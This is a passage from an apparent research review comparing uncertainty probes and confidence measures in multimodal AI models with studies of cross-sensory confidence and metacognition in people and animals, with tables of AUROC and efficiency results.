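The researchers trained this probe on 5,228 examples with spoken input, so the gain doesn't depend on transfer from text to speech. A model with completely separate uncertainty signals for text and speech could produce the same result.

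On the outside sets, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.545 for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. But next-token entropy is a weak measure of output-based uncertainty, because an answer often begins with a word such as "the", whose probability reveals little about whether the rest will be right. Comparing several complete answers might work better, but the model would have to generate them all before responding.

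Reading the signal so early may also explain why the probe misses mistakes in multi-step reasoning, which the model has not made yet. Waiting for two more chunks of the answer raised the average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.791, but by then the user might already have heard part of a wrong answer.

A stronger alternative to the probe is a router that uses GPT-5.4 mini to judge the transcript. In live tests on three sets of questions, it was 77.3% accurate, compared with 80.8% for the probe. It also added 0.64 seconds to the wait for questions that MiniCPM-o answered itself in both systems, although the average wait over all questions was almost the same.

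### Do hidden states add anything to output probabilities?

A probe's advantage can shrink when the competing method also learns from labelled data. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a word-count classifier's, but only 0.033 higher than a fitted entropy score's (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). With 135 groups of problems, the study was too small to show whether the probe had a useful advantage over the entropy score or none.

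Hidden states and output probabilities may also be useful together. In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to predict whether a vision-language model's answer was correct. Its inputs were the question and answer text, the probability of each answer token, and the vision-language model's hidden states. They then removed some of these inputs to see how much each contributed. The results below are for LLaVA-13B on questions that require both an image and general knowledge.

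| Information given to the transformer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.59 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.80 |
| Text and hidden states | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.84 |

Adding information from either the hidden states or the token probabilities raised the AUROC by about 0.21, but adding both raised it by only 0.24. Most of the useful information in the hidden states is therefore also in the token probabilities, at least for this model and dataset.

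Hidden states may matter more when a picture lacks the evidence needed to answer a question. On questions about photographs taken by blind people, many of which are unanswerable, an earlier method that used only hidden states reached 0.86 with LLaVA-7B, while one based on token probabilities reached 0.81. The difference was about 0.04 in Qwen-VL and 0.01 or less in the other two models. The two methods used different kinds of network, which could also explain the differences.

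### Which modality is at fault?

A user who receives a warning needs to know whether to retake the photograph or rephrase the question. A signal that works the same way for every modality isn't enough to determine this, because it indicates only that something is wrong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested how well current methods detect problems from different sources. They used questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, grouped by whether the problem lay in the image, the question, or the relation between the two. In the last group, for example, a person might ask about "the bottle" when the photograph shows several. These are the AUROCs for separating each group from clear cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

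| Method | Image | Question | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| BICR, a trained probe | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The probe was the best method for poor images, but it was close to chance when the image and question didn't fit together. These mismatches were also the hardest problems for semantic entropy in most of the nine models. Testing a probe only on blurry photographs and badly worded questions would miss this weakness.

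The results for poor images are also easy to misread because they can partly reflect answer length. In Gemma 4 12B, answer length separated poor images from clear cases with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of questions about poor images but only 3% of the clear ones, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best method based on repeated answers reached an AUROC of only 0.67.

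They compared each kind of problem only with clear cases, so their results don't show whether any method can tell a poor image from a poor question. High scores for both suggest that semantic entropy would flag the two similarly. Separate probes for each cause of failure, like those Vo and colleagues trained, are better for choosing a remedy.

### What each method costs

The methods differ most in whether they need graded answers and access to the model's weights.

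| Method | Graded answers for training | Access to the model | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | Text | Almost none |
| Token entropy or P(True) | None | Output probabilities | One more pass |
| Semantic entropy | None | Text | About ten more answers |
| UMPIRE | None | Weights, or an open substitute model | A few more answers |
| External embeddings | None, or about 25 | Text, including the reasoning | Several answers and a separate encoder |
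| He and colleagues' probe | 5,228 | Weights | Almost none |
| HARMONY | About 2,000 to 6,000 | Weights | A small transformer |

A probe can need less data than the last two rows suggest. HARMONY needed about 2,000 graded answers just to match a simple score based on token probabilities, but it trains a network with 113 million parameters. Srey and colleagues found that a few hundred answers were often enough for simpler probes on text. The probe from He and colleagues also adds very little delay. Its score is typically available 45 milliseconds into processing a spoken question, with no extra pass through the model.

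Methods that need no training still need some graded answers from each modality. Without them, an operator would not have discovered that self-consistency was misleading for Gemini on audio. Ghinassi et al. recommend checking for this problem before using these scores to route questions. Choosing a threshold also requires data like those the system will encounter. He et al. set their threshold to escalate half of the questions, but it escalated 21% of one outside set and 63% of another.

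The routing system could also be used to measure how much a shared signal would reduce the need for graded answers. On the SD-QA recordings, MiniCPM-o answered 49% of questions correctly on its own. Escalating questions at random raised accuracy to 74.6%, while using the speech-trained probe to choose which questions to escalate raised it to 83%. If He and colleagues replaced that probe with their text-trained one and kept the escalation rate the same, the accuracy would show how much of the 8-point gain is possible without any graded answers to spoken questions.

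## Do people and animals use one confidence signal across the senses?

He and colleagues' routing system compares every risk score with the same threshold. If it also handled photographs, a given score would have to indicate the same risk for a picture as for a spoken question. People have a similar problem when deciding whether to trust their eyes or their ears. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how they solve it, and their experiments distinguish several possible meanings of "one confidence signal".

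### Three claims about shared confidence

If people have a *common scale*, a given level of confidence means the same thing in every sense, so they can directly compare how sure they are of something they saw with how sure they are of something they heard. If they have a *common computation*, the brain turns evidence into confidence by the same procedure in every sense. If they have a *common neural code*, the same pattern of brain activity represents confidence whichever sense supplies the evidence.

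Each claim could be true without the others. Two mercury thermometers, one marked in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, work in the same way but have different scales. A mercury thermometer and a digital one that both show Celsius share only the scale. Similarly, the same neurons could signal confidence for sights and sounds but fire faster overall for sounds. The code would then be common, but the same firing rate would stand for different levels of confidence in sights and sounds.

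### How researchers measure confidence

In a typical experiment, a person makes a simple decision, such as which of two tones is higher, and then rates their confidence. In other experiments, the person makes two decisions and chooses the one they are more confident in, which avoids differences in how people use rating scales. Researchers usually match difficulty across the senses with a staircase, which makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes until accuracy settles near a target. Otherwise, people might be less confident in the hearing task only because it was harder.

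Animals can't rate their confidence, so researchers infer it from behavior. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which monkeys earned a reward for correctly judging the direction of moving dots. On some trials, they could take a smaller but certain reward instead. A monkey that takes the certain reward mainly when it would have been wrong behaves as if it knows when it is unsure. With rats, researchers can delay the reward and measure how long the animal waits before giving up.

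*Metacognition across sensory modalities* (Beck, Peña-Vivas et al., 2019) distinguishes three measures. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. *Metacognitive bias* is a tendency to report high or low confidence whether or not the decision was right. *Metacognitive efficiency* is sensitivity relative to how well the person performs the task.

Efficiency matters because sensitivity rises when a task gets easier, even if self-monitoring stays the same. Suppose the evidence for two alternatives follows two Gaussian distributions whose means are d′ standard deviations apart, and a person's confidence rises with the distance between the evidence and the midpoint, with no added noise. At a d′ of 1, the person is right 69% of the time, and confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66. At a d′ of 2, accuracy rises to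 84% and the AUROC to 0.80, only because the evidence is clearer.

To correct for this, researchers calculate meta-d′, the value of d′ that a perfect user of the evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Then

efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

If someone's decisions have a d′ of 1.2 but their ratings fit a meta-d′ of 0.6, their efficiency is 0.5, so half the sensitivity was lost between the decision and the rating. An efficiency of 1 means nothing was lost. Efficiency can exceed 1 when people gain information after the decision, for example by noticing a slip.

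The correction isn't complete. *Pharmacological Elevation of Catecholamine Levels Improves Perceptual Decisions, But Not Metacognitive Insight* reports that raising levels of catecholamines, a group of chemical messengers linked to arousal, improved perceptual sensitivity more than metacognitive sensitivity. One explanation is that confidence has its own noise in addition to sensory noise, so reducing only the sensory noise improves decisions more than confidence ratings. Two senses could therefore differ in efficiency even if the same process monitored both.

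### Comparing a sight with a sound

*Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition* (de Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian, 2016) is the most direct test of a common confidence scale. It analyzed results from 20 of the 24 volunteers recruited. In the visual task, volunteers judged whether the second of two striped patches was rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from the first. In the auditory task, they judged whether the second of two tones was higher or lower. Staircase procedures adjusted the difficulty of both tasks to hold accuracy at about 80%.

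After every two decisions, the volunteers chose the one they were more confident in. Each volunteer completed four blocks of 100 pairs. In two blocks, both decisions in a pair used the same sense, and in the other two, one was visual and the other auditory. If vision and hearing had separate confidence scales, converting between them should have added errors, so the volunteers' choices should have reflected the quality of their decisions less accurately in the mixed blocks.

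To measure this, the researchers compared how finely the volunteers could discriminate the stimuli on the trials they chose with how finely they could on those they rejected. The figures below are the difference between the two, as a percentage of their average.

| Task | Both decisions in the same sense | One decision in each sense |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 62 | 71 |
| Hearing | 39 | 30 |

The average is 50.5% in both columns, so mixing the senses did not lower it. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the average of the two tasks, the data were 4.3 times as likely if mixing does not lower the figure as if it does. For hearing alone, where the figure did fall in the mixed blocks, the Bayes factor was only 2.5. These results favor a common scale, but not overwhelmingly.

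One of the four excluded participants chose the auditory decision in 86% of mixed pairs. Excluding someone with such a strong preference makes the measurements cleaner, but that person's confidence in sights and sounds may have been on different scales.

Because the tasks were matched in difficulty, with accuracy near 80% in both, volunteers could also have chosen between a tone and a patch without a common confidence scale. They could have compared each decision with others of its own kind, then chosen a tone that was easy for a tone over a patch that was hard for a patch. Tasks of unequal difficulty would distinguish the two strategies. If people judged 90% of tones and 65% of patches correctly, those using a common scale of probable correctness should choose the tone much more often, while those ranking within each task would choose tones and patches about equally.

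The volunteers could also have used response time to compare their confidence in two decisions. They answered faster when they were more confident, and after the researchers removed the influence of the stimulus, this speed-up was almost the same for both senses. Someone who chose the faster decision, allowing for the usual speed of each task, would have done about as well in the mixed blocks as in the others. A scale based on speed would still be common to both senses, but it would not require the brain to represent uncertainty about sights and sounds in the same form.

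The mixed blocks slowed people down. Once the researchers had accounted for the stimuli, visual decisions took 75 milliseconds longer and auditory ones 116 milliseconds longer. Confidence choices between decisions took 650 milliseconds instead of 585, a difference that could be due to chance. De Gardelle and colleagues suggest that constant switching between tasks made people tired, although converting between scales might also take time. Volunteers whose perceptual decisions slowed more also tended to slow more in their confidence choices, which supports the tiredness explanation.

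Confidence in one sense may also determine how much it influences another. Gao (2025) describes an experiment with 99 participants using low- and high-energy visual motion. In a purely visual task, participants were more confident but less accurate with high-energy motion. When they judged the motion of sounds, high-energy visual motion influenced them more than low-energy motion, though both were irrelevant to the task. The influence of vision therefore followed confidence rather than accuracy, as expected if hearing and vision exchange information on a scale of confidence. However, high-energy motion might also attract more attention, which could increase its influence without any comparison of confidence.

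### Why touch can feel more certain

Results for touch seem to conflict with the idea that the senses share a common confidence scale. In *Confidence is higher in touch than in vision* (Fairhurst, Travers and colleagues, 2018), 24 people judged raised shapes like an upside-down T. The horizontal bar was always 30 millimeters long, and the vertical one ranged from 18 to 34. People looked at the shape in one block and felt it with two swipes of a finger in another. They decided whether the vertical bar was longer or shorter than the horizontal one, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

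In this arrangement, vertical bars look and feel longer than they are. People judged the two bars equal when the vertical one was 24.6 millimeters long by sight or 23.1 by touch. Vision was more precise, and average confidence was higher in vision (5.49) than in touch (4.99). But when the vertical bar was within about 2 millimeters of the length that seemed equal, people were more confident judging by touch. They were more confident judging by sight only when one bar was clearly longer.

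Fairhurst and colleagues conclude that confidence doesn't follow the same mapping in vision and touch. To check whether vision's greater precision could explain the pattern, they simulated an ideal observer with twice as much noise in touch as in vision. At the point where the bars seemed equal, this observer was 75% confident on average in both senses, unlike the participants.

The ideal observer knows how noisy each sense is, but people may not fully allow for this. Suppose an observer has the same noise levels as in the simulation (1 unit for vision and 2 for touch) but reports high confidence whenever the perceived difference between the bars is more than 1 unit, whichever sense it comes from. The table shows how often that observer would report high confidence.

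| True difference from the point of equality | Vision | Touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units (ambiguous) | 32% | 62% |
| 3 units (clear) | 98% | 86% |

This reproduces the pattern in the experiment. In ambiguous cases, noise often makes the bars feel clearly different when they are not, and the observer treats that difference as real. The rule also fits the study's finding that efficiency was close to 1 in both senses, because within each sense a larger perceived difference still means a better chance of being right. The experiment is good evidence that equal confidence in touch and vision doesn't always mean equal accuracy. It is weaker evidence that observers compute confidence differently in the two senses, since a single rule that ignores noise would produce the same pattern.

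### One computation with different settings

West, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Modality independent or modality specific?*, directly tested whether people take noise into account. Participants sorted striped patches by orientation, or tones by pitch, into two categories and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In one task, the categories had different averages. In a harder task, they had different spreads, with one category inside the range of the other. The researchers also varied the patches' contrast and the tones' loudness. After excluding four of the twelve participants, they compared three classes of model.

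In the simplest class, confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the boundary between the categories, as in the rule for touch above. In scaled models, the distance needed for a given level of confidence also depends on the noise σ, for example:

threshold = a + bσ

When b is positive, a faint tone must be further from the boundary than a loud one to produce the same confidence. In the Bayesian models, confidence reflects the probability that the decision is right.

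West and colleagues found that scaled models best explained confidence in both senses and both tasks, which supports a common computation. But when they fitted one model to the visual and auditory data together, the best version had a separate value of every parameter for each sense. Vision and hearing therefore seem to use the same computation with different parameter values.

The Bayesian models fitted relatively poorly, especially in the harder task. If they had fitted best, a common scale would have followed almost automatically, because a 75% chance of being right means the same thing in any sense. With scaled thresholds, a confidence level means the same thing in vision and hearing only if each sense has suitable settings. People might learn these settings through experience, which would explain how de Gardelle and colleagues' volunteers could compare sights and sounds without extra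 errors. Touch might have less suitable settings because people rarely need to judge the lengths of small bars with a fingertip.

In *Behavioral, modeling, and electrophysiological evidence for supramodality in human metacognition*, Faivre, Filevich and colleagues (2018) modeled confidence in a task where people received evidence from sight and hearing at once. The best-fitting models computed confidence from a combined representation of the sights and sounds. Porte, in *Audiovisual congruency drives confidence in presence and absence*, reports that people detected a faint sight and sound together more accurately than either alone, but that their metacognitive efficiency did not improve. We would expect this if one process computed confidence from the combined evidence, though separate processes of similar quality could give the same result.

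### Does good self-monitoring carry over from one sense to another?

If the same process monitors every sense, people who judge their own accuracy well in one sense should also do so in others. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011) found that this metacognitive ability was strongly correlated across two visual tasks, although people's performance on the tasks was not. Faivre and colleagues found that metacognitive efficiency was also correlated among auditory, tactile, visual and audiovisual tasks.

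Beck and colleagues obtained a more mixed result with vision, warmth and pain. Their 36 participants decided which of two patterns had higher contrast, which of two warm touches on the hand was warmer, and which of two hot touches was more painful. They rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 4. Average efficiency was similar in the three tasks, at 0.90 for vision, 1.00 for warmth and 0.88 for pain.

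| Senses | Efficiency | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and warmth | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Vision and pain | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Warmth and pain | 0.12 | 0.78 |

People who monitored their own performance well in a visual task also tended to do so in a warmth task, even though their accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. This skill did not seem to extend to pain, which is surprising because the same device delivered both warmth and pain, at different temperatures.

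Beck and colleagues offer two explanations. Pain may have its own monitoring process, or a single process may serve all three senses but also respond to the arousal and unpleasantness that pain causes. People differ in how strongly they react to pain, so those reactions could hide an ability shared across the senses.

The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because each person's efficiency was estimated from only 160 trials per task, and such estimates are noisy. In a model that accounts for this noise, the correlation between vision and pain had a 95% interval from −0.71 to 0.87, which includes the model's estimate of 0.69 for vision and warmth.

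A small sample may also explain why Fairhurst and colleagues found no significant correlation between efficiency in vision and in touch. Their analysis covered 23 people, with 72 trials in each sense. Even if the true correlation were 0.42, a study with 23 people would miss it about half the time.

In Beck and colleagues' study, people who were more confident on average in one sense also tended to be more confident in each of the others. People may have a general level of confidence that applies to all their senses, or some may just prefer the upper end of a four-point scale. Asking people which of two decisions they are more confident in, as de Gardelle and colleagues did, would remove much of the effect of such preferences.

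Correlations in efficiency are compatible with a common computation but don't establish one. Someone who was sleepy or paid little attention to the ratings would do badly with every sense, even if each had its own monitoring process. The correlations also can't show whether the senses share a neural code, because testing that requires brain measurements.

### A decoder for visual errors, tested on sounds

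In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025) looked for a code shared across the senses using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They analyzed data from 21 participants, training a decoder on one sense and testing it on another, much as a probe can be transferred between modalities in a model.

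In the visual task, participants saw two fields of dots for 300 milliseconds and quickly decided which contained more. The researchers didn't mention confidence until this task was over. Participants then judged, without time pressure, whether the second of two tones was higher or lower, and rated their confidence after each decision. The researchers set the difficulty of both tasks to produce about 84% accuracy.

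About a third of a second after a person makes a mistake, the electrical potential towards the back of the scalp becomes more positive. Researchers call this the error positivity, or Pe. In *Distinct EEG correlates of confidence and error monitoring*, Rausch (2020) describes it as a marker of awareness of having made an error. Davidson and colleagues trained a linear decoder to separate visual errors from correct responses using activity recorded from all electrodes 250 to 350 milliseconds after the response.

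Without retraining, the decoder also separated right from wrong decisions about tones. It did so later, from 457 to 625 milliseconds after the response, which fits the slower Pe in the auditory task. Decoders trained on activity after the visual stimulus, instead of after the response, did not transfer to the auditory task. The overlap therefore seems to lie in how the brain evaluates a decision after making it, not in how it processes the dots and tones.

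The decoder's output also predicted confidence ratings. Among the decisions about tones that participants rated as probably right, confidence tended to be lower when their brain activity resembled that of a visual error. The visual task never asked for confidence, so the decoder could not have learned activity related to giving a rating.

The decoder gave correct auditory decisions a low probability of error, but it never gave auditory errors a probability significantly above 50%. A fixed threshold of 50% would therefore have missed many errors, so the result supports a partly common code for confidence but not a common scale. The probabilities for errors may have stayed this low partly because participants rarely noticed their mistakes about tones. On 77% of errors, they gave a rating between a guess and certainty that they were right.

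The correlation with confidence also appeared among errors that participants had rated as probably right, but not among correct decisions. Davidson and colleagues point out that the analysis of correct decisions had fewer trials, about 251 per person compared with 281 for all decisions rated as right. That difference would widen the margin of error by only about 6%. The decoder may therefore detect a vague sense of having made a mistake more than ordinary variation in confidence. If confidence and error monitoring have distinct EEG correlates, as Rausch argues, a common code for errors need not extend to confidence.

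### What else could a decoder detect?

A confidence decoder trained on one sense can work on another by detecting something that merely accompanies confidence, such as response time. People usually answer faster when they are sure, so a decoder that detected only traces of a slow response would appear to detect low confidence, whichever sense was tested.

In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, visual errors were slightly faster than correct responses (0.43 seconds against 0.46) because many were hasty guesses, whereas auditory errors were slower (1.27 seconds against 0.99). A decoder that had learned from the visual trials to associate fast responses with errors would have done worse than chance on the tones, so response time is unlikely to explain the transfer.

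Movement preparation is harder to rule out as an explanation for a shared confidence signal. Faivre and colleagues found similar EEG markers of confidence in visual and audiovisual tasks, but these markers appeared before the response and reflected preparation for movement. A person who is sure which button to press may prepare the movement earlier or more completely, whichever sense provided the evidence. The comparison is also a weak test of a common code because both tasks included visual stimuli.

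Movement may contribute to confidence as well as accompany it. Faivre (2020) cites evidence that people judge decisions more accurately when they commit to them with an action than when they only observe them. If the brain uses the ease of preparing a movement as a cue to confidence, the senses share a motor signal that represents readiness to act instead of the quality of the evidence. Researchers could test this by having people respond to sights with a hand and to sounds with their voice, or by telling them which button means "higher" only after they have decided. A decoder that relied on preparation for a particular movement should then fail.

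Arousal could have a similar effect. Realizing that one may have made a mistake can be surprising or unpleasant, and the resulting change in alertness may produce much the same scalp activity after a visual task as after an auditory one. This would also explain why Davidson and colleagues' decoder worked only on activity after the response. To test this, researchers could play a sudden noise after some correct decisions. If the decoder labeled those decisions as errors, it would be detecting surprise. Researchers could also measure pupil size or heart rate and check whether the decoder still predicted confidence after controlling for arousal.

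### Shared regions and shared patterns in the human brain

Brain imaging locates activity more precisely than EEG does, but most of the relevant imaging work compares perception with memory rather than one sense with another. Vaccaro and Fleming combined the results of 47 imaging studies in *Thinking about thinking*. Parts of the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the insula tracked confidence in both memory and decision-making. The parahippocampal cortex was more involved in judgements about memory, and an area at the front of the right prefrontal cortex in judgements about decisions.

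An overlap between regions doesn't imply a common neural code, because each region contains millions of neurons, and different groups of them could represent confidence in memory and in perception. In *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to compare patterns of activity within regions during confidence judgements. They matched the perception and memory tasks for stimuli and performance, so differences in either couldn't explain the results. They found patterns common to both tasks and patterns specific to one.

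Davidson and colleagues describe one way to reconcile such findings. General confidence signals in frontal and parietal circuits may feed into more specific ones at the front of the prefrontal cortex, which represent what the confidence is about. A general signal would help in deciding whether to look for more information, and a specific one in deciding where to look. Both would be confidence signals, so finding one wouldn't count against the other.

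A confidence process shared by the senses may not extend to memory. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that metacognition in monkeys was highly specific to either memory or perception. The researchers also applied single magnetic pulses to the brain and found that an area of the prefrontal cortex was critical to metacognition independently of task performance. These results don't show whether monkeys have a common confidence signal for sights and sounds.

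### Single neurons in rats

The most direct evidence for a common neural code comes from recordings of individual cells. In *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe involved in evaluating rewards, while rats made choices based on either smells or sounds. Single neurons encoded confidence in the same way for both senses. EEG and fMRI combine the activity of many cells, so they can't show that the same neurons are involved in both senses.

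Masset and colleagues required the signal to behave as a statistical calculation of confidence predicts, which helps to distinguish it from a signal of difficulty. Confidence in right choices should be high when the evidence is strong. But a rat can choose wrongly in an easy case only if noise has distorted the evidence, and the distorted evidence will usually lie near the boundary between the options, so confidence in wrong choices should fall as the task gets easier. A signal that tracked only difficulty would be the same for right and wrong choices about equally easy stimuli.

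The neurons' activity also predicted how long a rat waited for its reward and how it adjusted its choices on later trials. In a separate experiment, Lak, Costa and colleagues found that rats need this brain area to match their waiting time to their confidence (*Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*). This indicates that the area does more than carry a signal that accompanies confidence.

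Adjustments to later choices also carry over between the senses. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* reports that when rats made decisions about smells and sounds in random order, a difficult decision about a sound affected the next choice about a smell, and vice versa. The paper attributes this to changes in the value the rat assigns to each action. An unexpected reward makes the rewarded action more attractive next time, whatever the stimulus. The transfer therefore requires confidence to influence the value of actions, but the rat need not compare its confidence in smells and sounds directly.

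Expected reward is also the main alternative explanation for the neural recordings. In these tasks, a rat receives a reward only for a correct choice, so confidence and expected reward are nearly the same. Expected reward would be the same for smells and sounds because both lead to the same drink. De Gardelle and colleagues similarly suggest that the same brain regions may represent confidence and value in people, because both need a common scale and many decisions require combining them.

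Varying the size of the reward could show whether a neuron represents confidence or expected reward. If it represents confidence, its activity should depend on the evidence but not on whether a correct choice earns a large or small drink. If it represents expected reward, it could be equally active for a doubtful choice with a large drink on offer and a confident choice with a small one. A signal of expected reward could still guide waiting equally well for smells and sounds, but researchers would need to know the size of the reward to infer the rat's uncertainty from it.

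## How far does the comparison between brains and models hold?

Researchers use similar methods to look for a confidence signal shared across modalities in brains and in models. Davidson and colleagues applied an EEG decoder for visual errors to decisions about tones, and He and colleagues applied a probe for typed questions to spoken ones. In both cases, the shared pattern could reflect something other than uncertainty.

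### Lesions, stimulation and choices

Damaging or stimulating part of a brain corresponds to erasing or adding information inside a model. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did both in Gemma 3 27B in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They gave the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and had it classify the answer as right or wrong. When they replaced the vectors for the answer's words with averages, the model barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09). Restoring a single hidden state at layer 30, at the line break after the answer, reversed about 74% of the drop.

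But overwriting the line break alone had almost no effect, because the last word of the answer carried much of the same information. Overwriting both had a larger effect at some layers than overwriting the last word alone. Similarly, a brain lesion that leaves confidence intact is weak evidence that the damaged area plays no role in confidence, because another area may carry the same signal. The researchers also found positions where a probe could decode the model's verdict but restoring the hidden state recovered nothing.

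De Gardelle and colleagues asked volunteers which of two decisions they were more confident in. The closest counterpart for models is *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025). Five models answered multiple-choice questions from 14 datasets, then saw pairs of questions with their own answers and chose the one they were more confident about. A rating system like the one used in chess turned these choices into a score for each answer. The researchers measured accuracy as the models withheld more of their least confident answers. On average, the new scores improved this measure by 3.5% over confidence stated as a number. All the questions were text, so the study doesn't show whether a model can compare its confidence across modalities.

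| | Brains | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Common scale | People compare a sight with a sound about as well as two sights or two sounds, but equal confidence in touch and vision can mean unequal accuracy. | There is no direct test across modalities. Within text, a probe's probabilities can be badly off in a new language. |
| Common computation | The same kind of formula fits confidence in vision and hearing, with different settings. | The gap between answer scores behaves similarly in simple visual tasks and one text task. |
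| Common code | Single neurons in rats signal confidence for smells and sounds. An EEG decoder for visual errors partly works on sounds. | Probes for typed questions predict errors on spoken ones in three of four models. Probes partly transfer between faulty videos and faulty questions. |

The evidence for a common computation in models comes from Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They gave multimodal models simple visual decisions like those in animal experiments, such as which of two patches had higher contrast, and measured confidence as the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. In Qwen2.5-VL, as the evidence got stronger, the gap grew for correct answers and shrank for wrong ones, the same pattern that Masset and colleagues required of confidence neurons in rats. The pattern also appeared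 when the model judged which of two named cities was larger, although only 61.8% of those answers were correct.

Many systems that base a choice on noisy evidence would show this pattern, so it doesn't imply that pictures and text share an internal code. The pattern also did not hold for questions about blurred scenes with several objects, where the gap for wrong answers did not shrink as the picture became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues caution that nobody knows how an ideal observer's confidence should behave in that task.

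The gap also does not provide a usable scale. In another test, the model had to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers about contrast, even though 91.2% of those were correct. The answers it kept were 99.95% correct. Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal because a rule that withheld the answers with the smallest gaps would have withheld almost the same ones. But although the model ranked its answers well, its threshold was far too strict, even within a single visual task.

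### Noise in the evidence, or an estimate of it?

Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, distinguish two kinds of representation in the brain. A *first-order representation* is about the world, such as the position of a car, and it can be noisy. A *higher-order representation* is about a first-order one, and may include an estimate of how noisy it is. For example, fog makes a driver's first-order representation of the road less reliable, whether or not the driver realizes it.

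Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain forms this estimate by combining a momentary reading of the noise with an expectation learned from experience:

p(noise | reading) ∝ p(reading | noise) × p(noise)

If the expectation about sensory noise is wrong, confidence will be wrong too. In a study by Winter and Peters, mistaken expectations about the noise in central and peripheral vision could explain why people's confidence did not match their accuracy.

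Neuroscientists can calculate from activity in the visual cortex how uncertain its representation of a line's tilt is, and people's judgements vary more when this uncertainty is high. Peters and Azimi Asrari point out that noise in the brain would affect decisions in this way even if the brain had no estimate of it. The finding therefore does not show that the brain estimates its own noise.

The same objection applies to most of the probes in multimodal models. Their training labels mark wrong answers or unanswerable cases, not the model's assessment of its own state, so a probe can use anything that predicts the label, including a poor representation of the picture. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* adds that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. In its experiments, using hidden states improved predictions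 of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the average failure rate of five other models predicted a language model's failures with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own hidden states.

The error-checking experiment with Gemma gives better evidence of a higher-order signal. A probe at the line break after the answer predicted which of its own wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.96), even though the instruction to judge the answer came later in the prompt. The probabilities of the answer's words did not predict this (0.48). However, the model was even better at judging wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, so the signal may reflect how well any answer fits the question rather than how the model arrived at its own.

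Crowded and blurred pictures could help show whether a probe reads a model's actual risk of error or the model's own estimate of that risk. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models to predict their accuracy before they answered any questions. Of 27 open-weight models, 22 predicted that they would count 21 to 50 objects about as accurately as one to three, but their accuracy fell. With blur, 23 of 25 predicted too large a drop. Researchers could select a set of crowded pictures and a set of blurred ones on which a model is equally accurate, then apply a probe trained on typed questions, which can't have learned what blur looks like. The probe should score both sets the same if it reads the actual risk, and score the blurred pictures as riskier if it reads the model's estimate.

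Another version would use the same picture each time, followed by a statement that the camera was faulty or that it had just passed an inspection. Because the text comes after the picture, the hidden states at the picture's positions, and any noise in them, would be identical, so any change in the probe's score at the end of the prompt would have to come from the text. If the score didn't change, the probe might be reading first-order noise, or an estimate that ignores expectations. If it did change, researchers could check that the probe wasn't just responding to the word "faulty" by using the same sentence about a camera that took a different photograph.

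### Measuring models like people

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied psychologists' measures of metacognition to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others. The table shows metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ / d′), with the AUROC of the confidence ratings in parentheses.

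| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
| Deleted "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

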